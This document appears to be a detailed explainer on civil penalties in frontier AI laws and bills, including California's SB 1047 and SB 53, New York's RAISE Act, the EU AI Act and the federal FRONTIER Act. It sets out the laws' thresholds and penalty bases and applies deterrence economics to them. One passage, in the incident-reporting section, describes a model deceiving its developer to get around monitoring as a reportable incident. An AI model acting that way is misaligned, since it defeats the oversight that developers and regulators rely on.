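# Civil penalties in frontier AI law: fines tied to training compute, flat fines per violation, and revenue thresholds

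## How a frontier AI law decides who can be fined and how much

A civil penalty is money that a company must pay to the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union include civil penalties in their laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and members of the US Congress have proposed them in bills. These laws and bills set the amount in different ways. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have capped fines at a percentage of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The state laws that followed specify a dollar amount. The EU uses a percentage of a company's worldwide revenue, and two newer American bills would fine companies for each day a violation lasts.

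Behind each of these fines lie several separate choices, and they are easiest to see in a single case.

### A missing safety framework

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue releases a very large model in New York in February 2027 and never publishes a safety framework for it. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended with effect from 1 January 2027, a developer of that size must write, follow and post on its website a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses, manages and reduces catastrophic risks. Required content includes the thresholds at which the company would treat a model as dangerous, how it protects unreleased models against theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. Legislators wrote in the act's findings that the major developers already publish such documents voluntarily, but that not all developers give consistent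 and sufficient information.

If the company does not publish the document, the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million over a first violation and up to $3 million over each later one.

Whether the attorney general can sue this company depends on the scope threshold, the size test that decides which companies a duty or a fine applies to. New York applies one test to the model and another to the company. The model test uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training the model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The compute threshold is 10^26 operations, which would take ten thousand chips about 116 days if each sustained 10^15 operations a second. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count too, so a developer can cross the threshold by further training a model that began below it. A general-purpose model above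 the threshold is a frontier model, and a company that has trained one, or begun to, is a frontier developer.

A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer with $2 billion in revenue meets this test. One with $400 million falls below the threshold and does not have to publish a framework.

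The rival still has some duties, because any frontier developer in New York must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights (its numerical parameters) or a loss of control over the model, if either leads to death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The $400 million company breaks the act if it fails to report an incident, but the $1 million and $3 million fines apply only to large frontier developers, so the threshold for the fines is higher than the threshold for the duty.

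The unit of violation is what counts as one violation, such as one missing document, one model or one day. New York's attorney general can seek a fine when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a false or misleading statement that the act forbids, fails to report an incident, or departs from its own framework. The act has no rule on whether a framework that stays missing for thirty days is one violation or thirty. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would create a federal regime much like the state ones, also has a ceiling of $1 million per violation. But it counts each day that a violation continues as a separate violation, so thirty days without a framework could cost $30 million.

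### Revenue as a threshold and revenue as a base

The penalty base is the quantity from which the maximum fine is calculated. In New York it is a fixed sum, though readers often mistake the law's $500 million revenue threshold for the base, because it is the largest number in the law and regulators in other fields do set fines as a share of revenue. California's SB 53 has the same threshold, and there revenue determines whom the attorney general can fine but not how much. A developer with $600 million in revenue and one with $60 billion face the same maximum of $1 million per violation.

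The EU AI Act uses revenue to set the maximum fine, but not to decide who can be fined. Under Article 101, a provider of general-purpose AI models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (the European term for revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any provider with turnover of €500 million or less, and it rises with turnover above that. A company with €60 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.8 billion.

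Frontier AI bills have also used the cost of training compute both to decide who can be fined and to set the amount. When New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the act applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on compute in total, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). Compute cost determined only who was liable, because fines in that version were capped at fixed sums, which Willkie (2025) gives as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for subsequent ones. SB 1047 would have used compute cost for both purposes. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, and it set the fine as a percentage of that cost.

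One way to tell a threshold from a base is to imagine the quantity doubling for a company already well over the threshold. If the maximum fine also doubles, the quantity is the base.

### From the maximum to an actual fine

A statutory maximum gives little indication of what a typical fine will be. New York's law allows a fine "not to exceed" the maximum, with the amount "determined based on the severity of the violation". The same maximum applies to a developer that publishes its framework two weeks late with one section missing and to a developer that never writes one, and severity is the only factor in that provision for setting different fines. California's SB 53 also makes the amount depend on severity. Article 101 requires the European Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the fine is proportionate.

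Repeat violations usually raise the maximum fine. In New York, a second violation raises it from $1 million to $3 million, and the fine within that limit then depends on severity.

Intent mostly affects whether there is a violation. New York's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The matching ban in the FRONTIER Act covers only a developer that "knowingly" gives inaccurate information in a transparency report. The European Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement. But the New York company's failure to publish its framework is a violation whatever the reason. The reason could still affect how severe the violation looks.

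The official who brings the case also varies. In California and New York, the state attorney general must bring it in court, and New York's act gives private parties no right to sue over violations. New York also has a new office inside its Department of Financial Services, called DIGIT, which receives the filings and incident reports. A large developer that fails to file its ownership and contact details there, or files false ones, faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, according to the National Law Review. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson declined to give details when reporters asked how the state would act against companies that do not register.

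The European Commission can fine a provider without going to court, though the provider can challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US Attorney General could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the federal reports.

### The laws and bills side by side

The table gives the main fine in each law or bill, with its status in early December 2026.

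| Law or bill | Status | Who can be fined | Penalty base | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Cost of the training compute | 10% of that cost for a first violation, 30% for a subsequent one |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers (revenue above $500 million) | Fixed sum | $1 million per violation |
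| RAISE Act as passed (New York) | Signed 19 December 2025; repealed and replaced by the amendment of 27 March 2026 | Developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute | Fixed sum | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for a subsequent one |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers (revenue above $500 million) | Fixed sum | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each subsequent one |
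| SB 315 (Illinois) | Enacted; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers (revenue above $500 million) | Fixed sum | $3 million for a subsequent violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Applicable since 2 August 2026 | Any provider of a general-purpose AI model | Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Bill, not passed | Frontier developers of any revenue, for the duties that apply to them | Fixed sum for each day | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for breach of an emergency order |
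| RAISE Act 2.0 (New York) | Bill, not passed | Frontier developers, including any that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years | Fixed sum for each day | $1 million a day for a first violation, $3 million a day for later ones |

SB 1047 would have treated the missing framework differently from the other laws. Its percentage fine would have applied to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. If the missing framework caused no such harm or threat, the attorney general could have sought an injunction, a court order to comply, but not the fine.

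The RAISE Act has two rows because much of what lawyers and journalists wrote about it in 2025 describes fines that no longer exist. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the legislature's version on 19 December 2025, after legislative leaders had agreed to change it. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists the agreed changes as a $500 million revenue requirement in place of the compute-cost thresholds, lower penalties, and an oversight office. The amendment reached the legislature on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports. It repealed and replaced the entire earlier article of the law, and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what they had been.

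The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts Illinois's maximum fine for subsequent violations at $3 million, the same as New York's. It compared the state fines in June 2026, when Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature. By 22 October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed Illinois with California and New York among the states that had enacted frontier AI laws.

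Only the broad terms of RAISE Act 2.0 are clear so far. According to PYMNTS, the proposal would keep New York's fines of $1 million and $3 million but impose them per day. It would also cover developers based on their spending, whether or not they have $500 million in revenue.

The FRONTIER Act's duty to publish a framework would fall on a developer that, over the preceding 36 months, had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a licensed outside body to assess its safety measures continuously. These revenue figures are three-year totals, so they are not directly comparable to the annual $500 million in the state laws. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The $10 million daily fine belongs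 to another part of the bill, which would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Whether federal law displaces the state fines

Congress can pre-empt state laws, which means displacing them with a federal law on the same subject. If it did so here, it would remove both the state duties and the fines for breaking them. As of early December 2026, the state fines appeared to remain in force. The FRONTIER Act, the most developed of the bills that would remove them, had not passed, and New York was preparing to enforce its own law. Its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

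Federal attempts to block state AI laws go back at least to the summer of 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget package. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funding. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* notes that an executive order cannot void a state statute as an act of Congress can, but warns of a period of legal uncertainty as challenges reach the courts. By June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

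In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft in June that would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum judged that this would affect the laws of California, New York and Illinois most. The FRONTIER Act was introduced and referred to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft by Senate negotiators would also override state AI laws.

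The pre-emption clause of the FRONTIER Act is narrower than the June draft's. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets, though "new" is a slightly odd word for SB 53, the California law, which was already in force when the office wrote the summary. The Act would not pre-empt laws of general application or rules on how people use AI.

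A state attorney general who had opted in could still sue for the federal fine, though a suit by the US Attorney General over the same violations would block or suspend the state's suit. Under pre-emption on these terms, the company with the missing framework could therefore face a higher maximum fine than it does now, and the same state official could still bring the case.

Those terms may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill, possibly without Obernolte, so that it would displace only state laws less stringent than the federal one. It is hard to say how a court would apply that test to fines, since a flat $3 million fine is larger than a fine of $1 million a day for a violation lasting one or two days, but smaller for one lasting four or more. The present bill has little time left in any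 case. Democrats won the House in November, and the bill will lapse unless the current Congress passes it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect.

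## What makes a fine large enough to deter

Whether $1 million is a high or a low maximum fine depends on what a company gains by breaking the law and how likely the state is to make it pay. In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1974, first published in 1968) assumed that people break a law when they expect to do better that way than by putting their time and money into something else. On that assumption, they are deterred by the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, George Stigler (1974) gives the example of a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, which is an expected penalty of $100.

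### Fines based on the gain and fines based on the harm

Suppose a developer can save $5 million by skipping a safety test that its own framework promises, and there is a 20% chance that the state finds out and collects a fine. If the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average outcome, it will run the test only when the expected penalty exceeds $5 million, so the fine must exceed $5 million divided by 0.2, or $25 million. In general, a gain-based fine must exceed g/p, where g is the gain and p is the probability of paying. Becker quotes a much older statement of the idea, Jeremy Bentham's rule that the evil of a punishment must exceed the advantage of the offence.

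A capped fine can deter only gains smaller than the cap multiplied by the chance of detection. If that chance is 20%, a $1 million cap deters only gains below $200,000.

| Chance of having to pay | Fine needed to deter a $5 million gain | Largest gain that a $1 million fine deters |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | above $100 million | just under $50,000 |
| 20% | above $25 million | just under $200,000 |
| 50% | above $10 million | just under $500,000 |
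| 100% | above $5 million | just under $1 million |

Even if the state caught every violator, a $1 million fine would not deter a company from skipping a $5 million test.

A company that keeps breaking the law is increasingly likely to be caught. Stigler gives the chance of at least one conviction in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of conviction for each offence. If a developer skips a required test on five models, with a 20% chance of detection each time, the state has a 67% chance of catching it at least once. With a $1 million fine per model, the developer's expected total fine is $1 million if the state has to find each violation separately, but about $3.4 million if finding one leads investigators to all five.

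Under the harm-based rule, the fine should be h/p, where h is the harm a violation causes or the average cost of the risk it creates. A company then expects to pay h for a violation, so it will break the law only if it gains more than h. In the example, suppose skipping the test creates an expected harm of $2 million. The fine is $10 million and the company expects to pay $2 million, so it skips the test and expects to come out $3 million ahead. If the expected harm were $8 million, the fine would be $40 million and the company would run the test.

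Becker accepts the first of these outcomes. He treats a fine as a price and uses antitrust law to show why that could be an advantage. If economists are right that monopolies do more harm than good, a fine equal to the harm will stop them. If some restraints of trade are worth more than the harm they do, the companies will carry on and compensate society. Becker notes that the fine has to exceed the harm when conviction is uncertain, and that this is the rationale for triple damages. Triple damages are exactly right if one violator in three pays. He also adds the cost of catching the violator to the fine.

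Stigler objected to counting the violator's gain as a benefit to society, because he saw no evidence that society puts a positive value on what a murderer or an arsonist gets from the crime. His objection is weaker for a skipped safety test, because the company could have spent the $5 million of staff time and computing on something useful. It is stronger for a false statement to a regulator, because the company usually gains only by misleading someone else. A legislature that wants to prevent all false statements needs the gain-based rule.

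Both rules require numbers that a regulator is unlikely to have. The company knows roughly what it saves by skipping a test, while the state has to guess. A gain-based fine can fail to deter if it is set even slightly too low. At a 20% chance of detection, a $24 million fine has an expected cost of $4.8 million, which doesn't deter a violation that saves $5 million. The harm-based rule leaves more room for error when the harm is far larger than the gain. If the same violation does $50 million of harm, the fine under that rule would be $250 million, and half that amount would still deter the company.

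### When company size matters

Neither h nor p measures how rich the company is. A $10 million fine takes the same amount from a developer with $600 million in revenue as from one with $60 billion, and a risk-neutral company weighs that amount against what it gains from the violation. On this theory, a fine worth a few hours' revenue is large enough if the violation gained the company a few minutes' worth, so the common complaint that fines on large companies amount to a few hours' revenue doesn't show that they are too small to deter.

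Bentham thought that fines should be a fixed share of the offender's fortune, because a fixed sum affects rich and poor so unequally. Becker replied that the fine should depend on the harm done, and not directly on the offender's income, if the aim is to reduce the total loss from offences rather than to take vengeance.

His conclusion depends on several assumptions that may not hold for AI developers. The most important is that a company's size has no effect on the harm or the gain. A model with a hundred million users can probably do more damage than the same model with a hundred thousand, so h may rise with size. The gain from releasing early also rises with size. Suppose a month of testing delays a release and costs the developer 1% of a month's revenue. That is $50 million for the company with $60 billion a year and $500,000 for the company with $600 million. At a 20% chance of detection,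 the fines needed to deter them from skipping the testing are $250 million and $2.5 million. A legislature that cannot observe these gains might reasonably use revenue as a stand-in for them.

Ability to pay also limits how much a fine can deter, mostly for small companies. A developer with $10 million in assets will treat a $25 million fine as a $10 million fine, because it can't lose more than it has. The revenue threshold in the state laws avoids much of this problem. But revenue is a poor guide to assets, because a company can take in $600 million a year and spend more than that on computing.

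The chance of detection may also differ with company size. If the state catches 40% of violations at a large company and 10% at a small one, deterring the same $2 million harm would take fines of $5 million and $20 million respectively. It isn't obvious whether large developers are more likely to be caught, because they have more employees who might report them and more journalists watching, but also bigger legal departments. Becker observes that a fixed fine gives rich and poor offenders the same incentive to spend money on avoiding it. A $1 million fine justifies spending at most $1 million on lawyers for either company. If the fine rises with revenue, companies with more revenue have reason to spend more to avoid it.

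Finally, the theory treats a company as a single person who both gains from the violation and pays the fine. But a manager may earn a bonus for shipping a model on time, while the shareholders pay a fine two years later, perhaps after the manager has left. A fine that is large enough for the company as a whole might have no effect on the person who decides to skip the test, unless the board passes the cost on to that person. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that lawsuits over AI harms would take years and probably end in fines too small to matter to the companies, and that executives should therefore also face personal liability. The case for personal liability does not depend on fines being small, because even a very large fine can fail to deter if the people making the decision don't bear it.

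### Higher fines for worse violations

A fine also has to leave a company with a reason not to do something worse. Economists call this marginal deterrence. In Stigler's example, a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000.

Suppose a developer finds a problem with a new model shortly before release. Publishing its transparency report late would save it $100,000 in overtime. Publishing on time but falsely stating that the model passed its tests would gain it $5 million by keeping the release on schedule. If the fine for each violation is $1 million and the chance of detection is 20%, the expected fine is $200,000 either way, which is enough to deter the late report but far too little to deter the lie. For the company to prefer the late report, the fine for the lie would have to exceed the fine for the late report by more than $24.5 million, which is the $4.9 million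 difference in gains divided by the 20% chance of detection.

The state laws leave some room for this, since the fine depends on severity and New York's attorney general could ask for a very small fine over a late report. But because fines for a first violation are capped at $1 million, the fines for the mildest and worst first violations can differ by at most $1 million, or $200,000 in expected terms. The FRONTIER Act allows a wider gap, since its maximum fine is ten times higher for defying an emergency order than for an ordinary violation.

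Enforcement can also create a gap between the expected penalties for serious and minor offenses. Stigler observed that the state pursues serious offenders more tenaciously, which raises their chance of punishment. With the same $1 million ceiling for both offenses, if the attorney general's office caught 80% of false safety claims and 20% of late reports, the expected penalties would be $800,000 and $200,000. This difference helps, but the lie would still be profitable.

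### Fines that deter too much

Legislatures need to consider h and p because a fine that is too large leads companies to spend too much on avoiding it. Economists call this over-deterrence. Suppose a report that arrives a month late does $100,000 of harm and the state is certain to notice. A harm-based fine would be $100,000. If the company faces a $30 million fine instead, it will be willing to spend almost $30 million to avoid being late, for example by holding back a useful model for weeks while lawyers check the paperwork.

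Stigler pointed out that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the difference between obeying the law and breaking it. The gain-based rule can be adjusted for this. If a company that breaks the law is fined with probability p, and one that obeys it is fined by mistake with probability q, only the difference deters, so the fine has to exceed g/(p − q). With a 20% chance of a fine for breaking the law and a 5% chance of one despite obeying it, deterring the violation that saves $5 million takes a fine of more than $33 million instead of $25 million. Such mistakes are quite possible under a law that requires developers to manage "catastrophic risk", since reasonable people disagree about what that involves.

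The most serious form of over-deterrence in AI law is probably discouraging developers from reporting incidents. Suppose a developer departs from its own framework and this leads to a critical safety incident, which it must report. The report will reveal the departure. If each violation carries a fine of $1 million, as it can in California, reporting costs the developer $1 million. If the developer stays silent, it would owe $2 million if the state discovered both the departure and the failure to report. Assuming a 20% chance of discovery, the expected cost of silence is $400,000. Reporting is cheaper only when the chance of discovery is above 50%.

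New York's higher maximum for later violations helps a little. If a court treated the failure to report as a second violation, the fines could total $4 million and the expected cost of silence would be $800,000. Reporting would be cheaper once the chance of discovery passed 25%. These figures assume the court imposes the maximum each time and leave out other reasons to report, such as fear of how customers would react to a leak. An attorney general could also remove the problem by asking for a much smaller fine from companies that report themselves. In the California example, a fine under $400,000 would be low enough. It is unclear whether a New York court, which has only the severity of the violation to guide it, would give credit for self-reporting.

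The frameworks have a similar problem, because each specific promise is one the company could later break. A developer that promises ten named tests with numerical limits takes on more risk than one that promises "appropriate evaluation". The required headings limit how much a company can leave out, but a cautious lawyer would still advise it to be vague, and a higher fine would give the lawyer more reason to do so.

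### What a missing document costs

Frontier AI laws contain two kinds of duty, and the rules for setting a deterrent fine lead to different amounts for each. Many duties are paperwork, such as publishing a framework, filing a transparency report and keeping contact details up to date. If a developer fails to publish its framework, nobody is hurt immediately, but regulators, customers and other researchers don't learn about a risk they might have acted on.

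Estimating h requires knowing how much the missing document raises the chance of a disaster. If it raises the chance of a $1 billion incident by one in ten thousand, the expected harm is $100,000, and at a 50% chance of detection the harm-based fine is $200,000. If it raises the chance by one in a thousand, the expected harm is $1 million and the fine is $2 million. New York's $1 million ceiling for a first violation is five times what it should be in the first case and half of what it should be in the second, and nobody has measured the probability well enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

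The gain-based rule is easier to use here because anyone can check whether a company has posted a framework on its website. With p close to 1, a $1 million fine deters any company that would gain less than about $1 million by not publishing. That gain is the staff time saved plus the value of keeping the company's safety practices private. $1 million may well be enough for a company that already has such practices and only needs to write them up.

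Checking whether the document is true is much harder, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a developer ran the tests it describes or left out an alarming result. The probability of detection might be only 10% or 20%, so the same $1 million fine would deter only gains below $100,000 or $200,000. A flat fine therefore works best for failures that are easy to detect, which are usually not the ones that hide the most risk.

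### When the harm is larger than any fine

Other duties directly affect the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a developer's framework promises protections against theft of its model weights, and the company drops them to save money. The state laws define catastrophic risk to include a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage. If the state waited for such an incident before fining the company, the harm-based rule would set the fine at more than $1 billion even if the company had been certain to pay, and more than $5 billion if the chance of paying had been 20%.

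Because the state can fine the company for dropping the protections, without waiting for a theft, the fine can be much smaller. If dropping them raises the chance of a $1 billion incident by one percentage point, the expected harm is $10 million, and the harm-based fine at a 20% chance of detection is $50 million. A developer with $500 million in revenue could probably pay that, but it is still far above New York's maximum, even for a repeat violation. The fine also grows in proportion to the size of the disaster. For a $100 billion catastrophe with the same probabilities, it would be $5 billion.

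A company may be unable to pay a fine large enough to deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this limit affects the care a company takes beforehand. In the model, an accident causing a loss ℓ occurs with probability p(x), which falls as the company spends more on care, x. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)ℓ. But a risk-neutral company with assets y, smaller than ℓ, can lose no more than y, so it minimises x + p(x)y and takes too little care. For example, a company with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000.

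Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets could cause a $20 billion disaster, and a $15 million security programme would cut the chance of that disaster from 1% to 0.7%. The programme is worth buying for society because it reduces the expected damage by $60 million (0.3% of $20 billion). If the developer must pay for any disaster it causes, however careful it was, it can still lose only its $2 billion, so the programme reduces its own expected loss by $6 million, from $20 million to $14 million. That is less than the programme costs, so the developer doesn't buy it.

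The result changes under a negligence rule, where the developer pays only if it was careless. Buying the programme then frees it from all liability, so it avoids the full $20 million. Shavell showed that a negligence rule gives stronger incentives for this reason, although it also fails if the developer's assets are low enough. With $1 billion in assets, the developer's expected loss from being careless is only $10 million, so it skips the programme again.

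Raising a statutory fine above what a company could pay does not add deterrence. Becker reached a similar conclusion about crimes such as murder, arguing that fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds the offender's resources.

### Injunctions, audits and liability

Fines may be the wrong tool for catastrophic risks, and the state may need to rely on preventing violations or finding them early. A court can order a company to stop regardless of its finances. The injunctions in SB 1047 and the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act both work this way. Shavell made the same point about safety regulation in general, arguing that a company required to take precautions before it operates will take them even if it could never pay for an accident. But regulators have to know which precautions to require, and for frontier models they often don't.

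Audits deter violations by making detection more likely. If an outside auditor raises the chance of catching a skipped safety test from 20% to 80%, the fine needed to deter a $5 million saving falls from $25 million to $6.25 million. Becker's theory suggests that the state would prefer to catch a few violators and fine them heavily, because if offenders are risk-neutral, this is cheaper than catching many and fining them lightly. A low cap on fines rules that out. Becker also cites a view common among people with judicial experience, that changing the probability of punishment affects offenders more than changing its severity, though his evidence was about street crime, not companies.

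Liability, which lets victims sue for compensation, removes the statutory cap, but a company still can't pay more than it has. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this problem among companies that sell AI legal services, many of which are young and have little money, and adds that the cost of proving a case often keeps victims from suing. Frontier developers are much richer, but the accidents people worry about are also larger.

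Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy when a company could cause losses larger than it could pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that premiums bring the expected losses forward and spread them over time, so the company pays for its risk every year. The law has to require the insurance because a company has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to cover. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a version modelled on nuclear power, in which developers would be liable for catastrophes up to a cap, whether or not they were at fault. The cap reduces what a company pays by less than it appears to, since a company already can't pay more than it has.

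Insurance only improves safety if the insurer can see how careful the company is. Shavell's example is an electric utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility has less reason to train them than it would without insurance, when its own $200 million would be at stake. Requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets instead can exclude companies that have few assets but ought to be allowed to operate (Shavell 2005, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*).

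Not everyone agrees that liability should grow. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers that join a private oversight scheme from tort suits over what users do with their models. It would not change liability under statutes, so developers could presumably still be fined for breaking a frontier AI law.

Defenders of fines can reply that all of these alternatives depend on information, much of which comes from the paperwork. A judge can't halt a danger that nobody has told the state about, auditors need records, and an insurer without information about a developer's risks has to guess at the premium. A fine that makes companies publish frameworks and report incidents therefore supports the other tools, even if it is tiny compared with the harm from a catastrophe. Shavell suspected that a combination would work best, because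 each remedy he considered had serious flaws.

This seems right for documents that a company has no strong reason to withhold, but it is less convincing when the document contains bad news. If an honest report would delay a release worth $100 million, a company that hides the problem comes out $99 million ahead even if the state is certain to catch it and fine it $1 million.

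## Fines set as a share of training compute cost

SB 1047 would have capped fines at 10% of a model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30% for a later one. These caps could have been far higher than the $1 million and $3 million maximums in the later state laws. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), based the compute cost on average cloud prices at the time of training.

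A developer that trained on its own chips would therefore have faced the same maximum fine as one that rented the same amount of computing, regardless of what each had paid.

Each percentage applied to the cost of training the model involved in the violation, not everything the developer had trained. Suppose a company trained one model for $140 million and another for $700 million. The maximum fine would have been $14 million for a first violation involving the cheaper model and $210 million for a second violation involving the more expensive one.

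### When the percentage fine applied

The attorney general could seek this fine only for a violation on or after 1 January 2026 that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

Any injury or property damage would have met this condition, because the penalty clause didn't use the term "critical harm". Most of the bill's duties were about preventing critical harm, which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. If a developer had neglected the cybersecurity protections that the bill required before training, and thieves had copied the model's weights, the violation would arguably have caused a theft of property, even though nobody was hurt.

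Paperwork violations would rarely have met the condition, because filing a document late seldom injures anyone. Developers would have had to publish a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could still have sought an injunction, damages, and legal fees for violations of these duties.

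Other breaches carried smaller fines that did not depend on harm. Companies that operated large computing clusters had to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model (one large enough to fall under the bill). Those that failed to do so risked fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a subsequent one, with a total cap of $10 million for related violations. Auditors who broke certain audit rules faced the same fines. A developer that retaliated against a whistleblower faced the penalty already set in California's Labor Code.

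It is a little odd that a cloud company could have been fined $50,000 for having no procedure for collecting a customer's contact details, while the customer would have faced no fine for failing to publish its safety protocol, as long as nothing dangerous followed.

### How the formula changed in 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), on 7 February 2024. As introduced, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models of similar ability, regardless of cost. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyzes the 20 March version, gives the fines as 10% and 30% of the cost of developing the model, "excluding labor".

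Development cost is a wider base than compute cost. It would presumably include data licences and the computing for experiments and failed runs, as well as the final training run. If a developer spent $140 million on the final run, $200 million on experiments and $60 million on data, the March formula would give maximum fines of $40 million and $120 million. The maximums would be $14 million and $42 million if they were based only on the compute cost of the final run. But a court using the March formula would have had to decide which expenses belonged to which model, and laboratories often use the same experiment to plan several models.

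On 5 June the California Legislature replaced development cost with the cost of training compute at cloud prices as the basis for the maximum fine. The same amendments added the requirement that a model's compute cost more than $100 million, which Wiener offered as reassurance to smaller developers. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a newsletter article about the amendments, describes the change to the fine in one sentence, as a clarification. That understates the change, which cuts the maximum by nearly two-thirds in the example above. The old formula still appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June.

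Until August, the attorney general could have sought the fine without showing any harm. The California Legislature's version of 3 July applied the percentages to any violation from 2026 onwards, including those by cloud companies. A cloud company with poor customer checks could apparently have owed a share of the training cost of a model someone else had built. Under that version, a court could order a developer to shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, but this condition did not apply to fines.

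In August, Wiener moved the harm requirement from the orders to the fines. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* says that developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, a change made in response to concerns about "premature enforcement". Under the final text, a court needed a showing of harm to impose the percentage fine but not to issue an order.

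### Working out the maximum fine

The cost of a training run depends on how many operations it takes, how fast the chips perform them, and what an hour on a chip costs:

cost = operations ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so they perform far fewer useful operations a second than their rated speed. Suppose each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A model trained with 10^26 operations would then need about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $139 million. The maximum fines would be $13.9 million for a first violation and $41.7 million for a subsequent one. The training cost is in line with expectations in 2024, when Encode Justice, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Senate committee that models of this size would cost at least $100 million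 to develop.

With five times as many operations, the run costs $694 million, and the maximum fine is $69 million for a first violation and $208 million for a subsequent one. These amounts are sensitive to the two assumptions, as shown in the table, which lists the maximums in the same order.

| Useful operations per second per chip | Price per chip-hour | Maximum fines, 10^26 operations | Maximum fines, 5 × 10^26 operations |
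|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^14 | $2 | $27.8 million; $83.3 million | $139 million; $417 million |
| 4 × 10^14 | $1 | None (model not covered) | $34.7 million; $104 million |
| 4 × 10^14 | $2 | $13.9 million; $41.7 million | $69.4 million; $208 million |
| 4 × 10^14 | $4 | $27.8 million; $83.3 million | $139 million; $417 million |
| 10^15 | $2 | None (model not covered) | $27.8 million; $83.3 million |
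| 10^15 | $4 | $11.1 million; $33.3 million | $55.6 million; $167 million |

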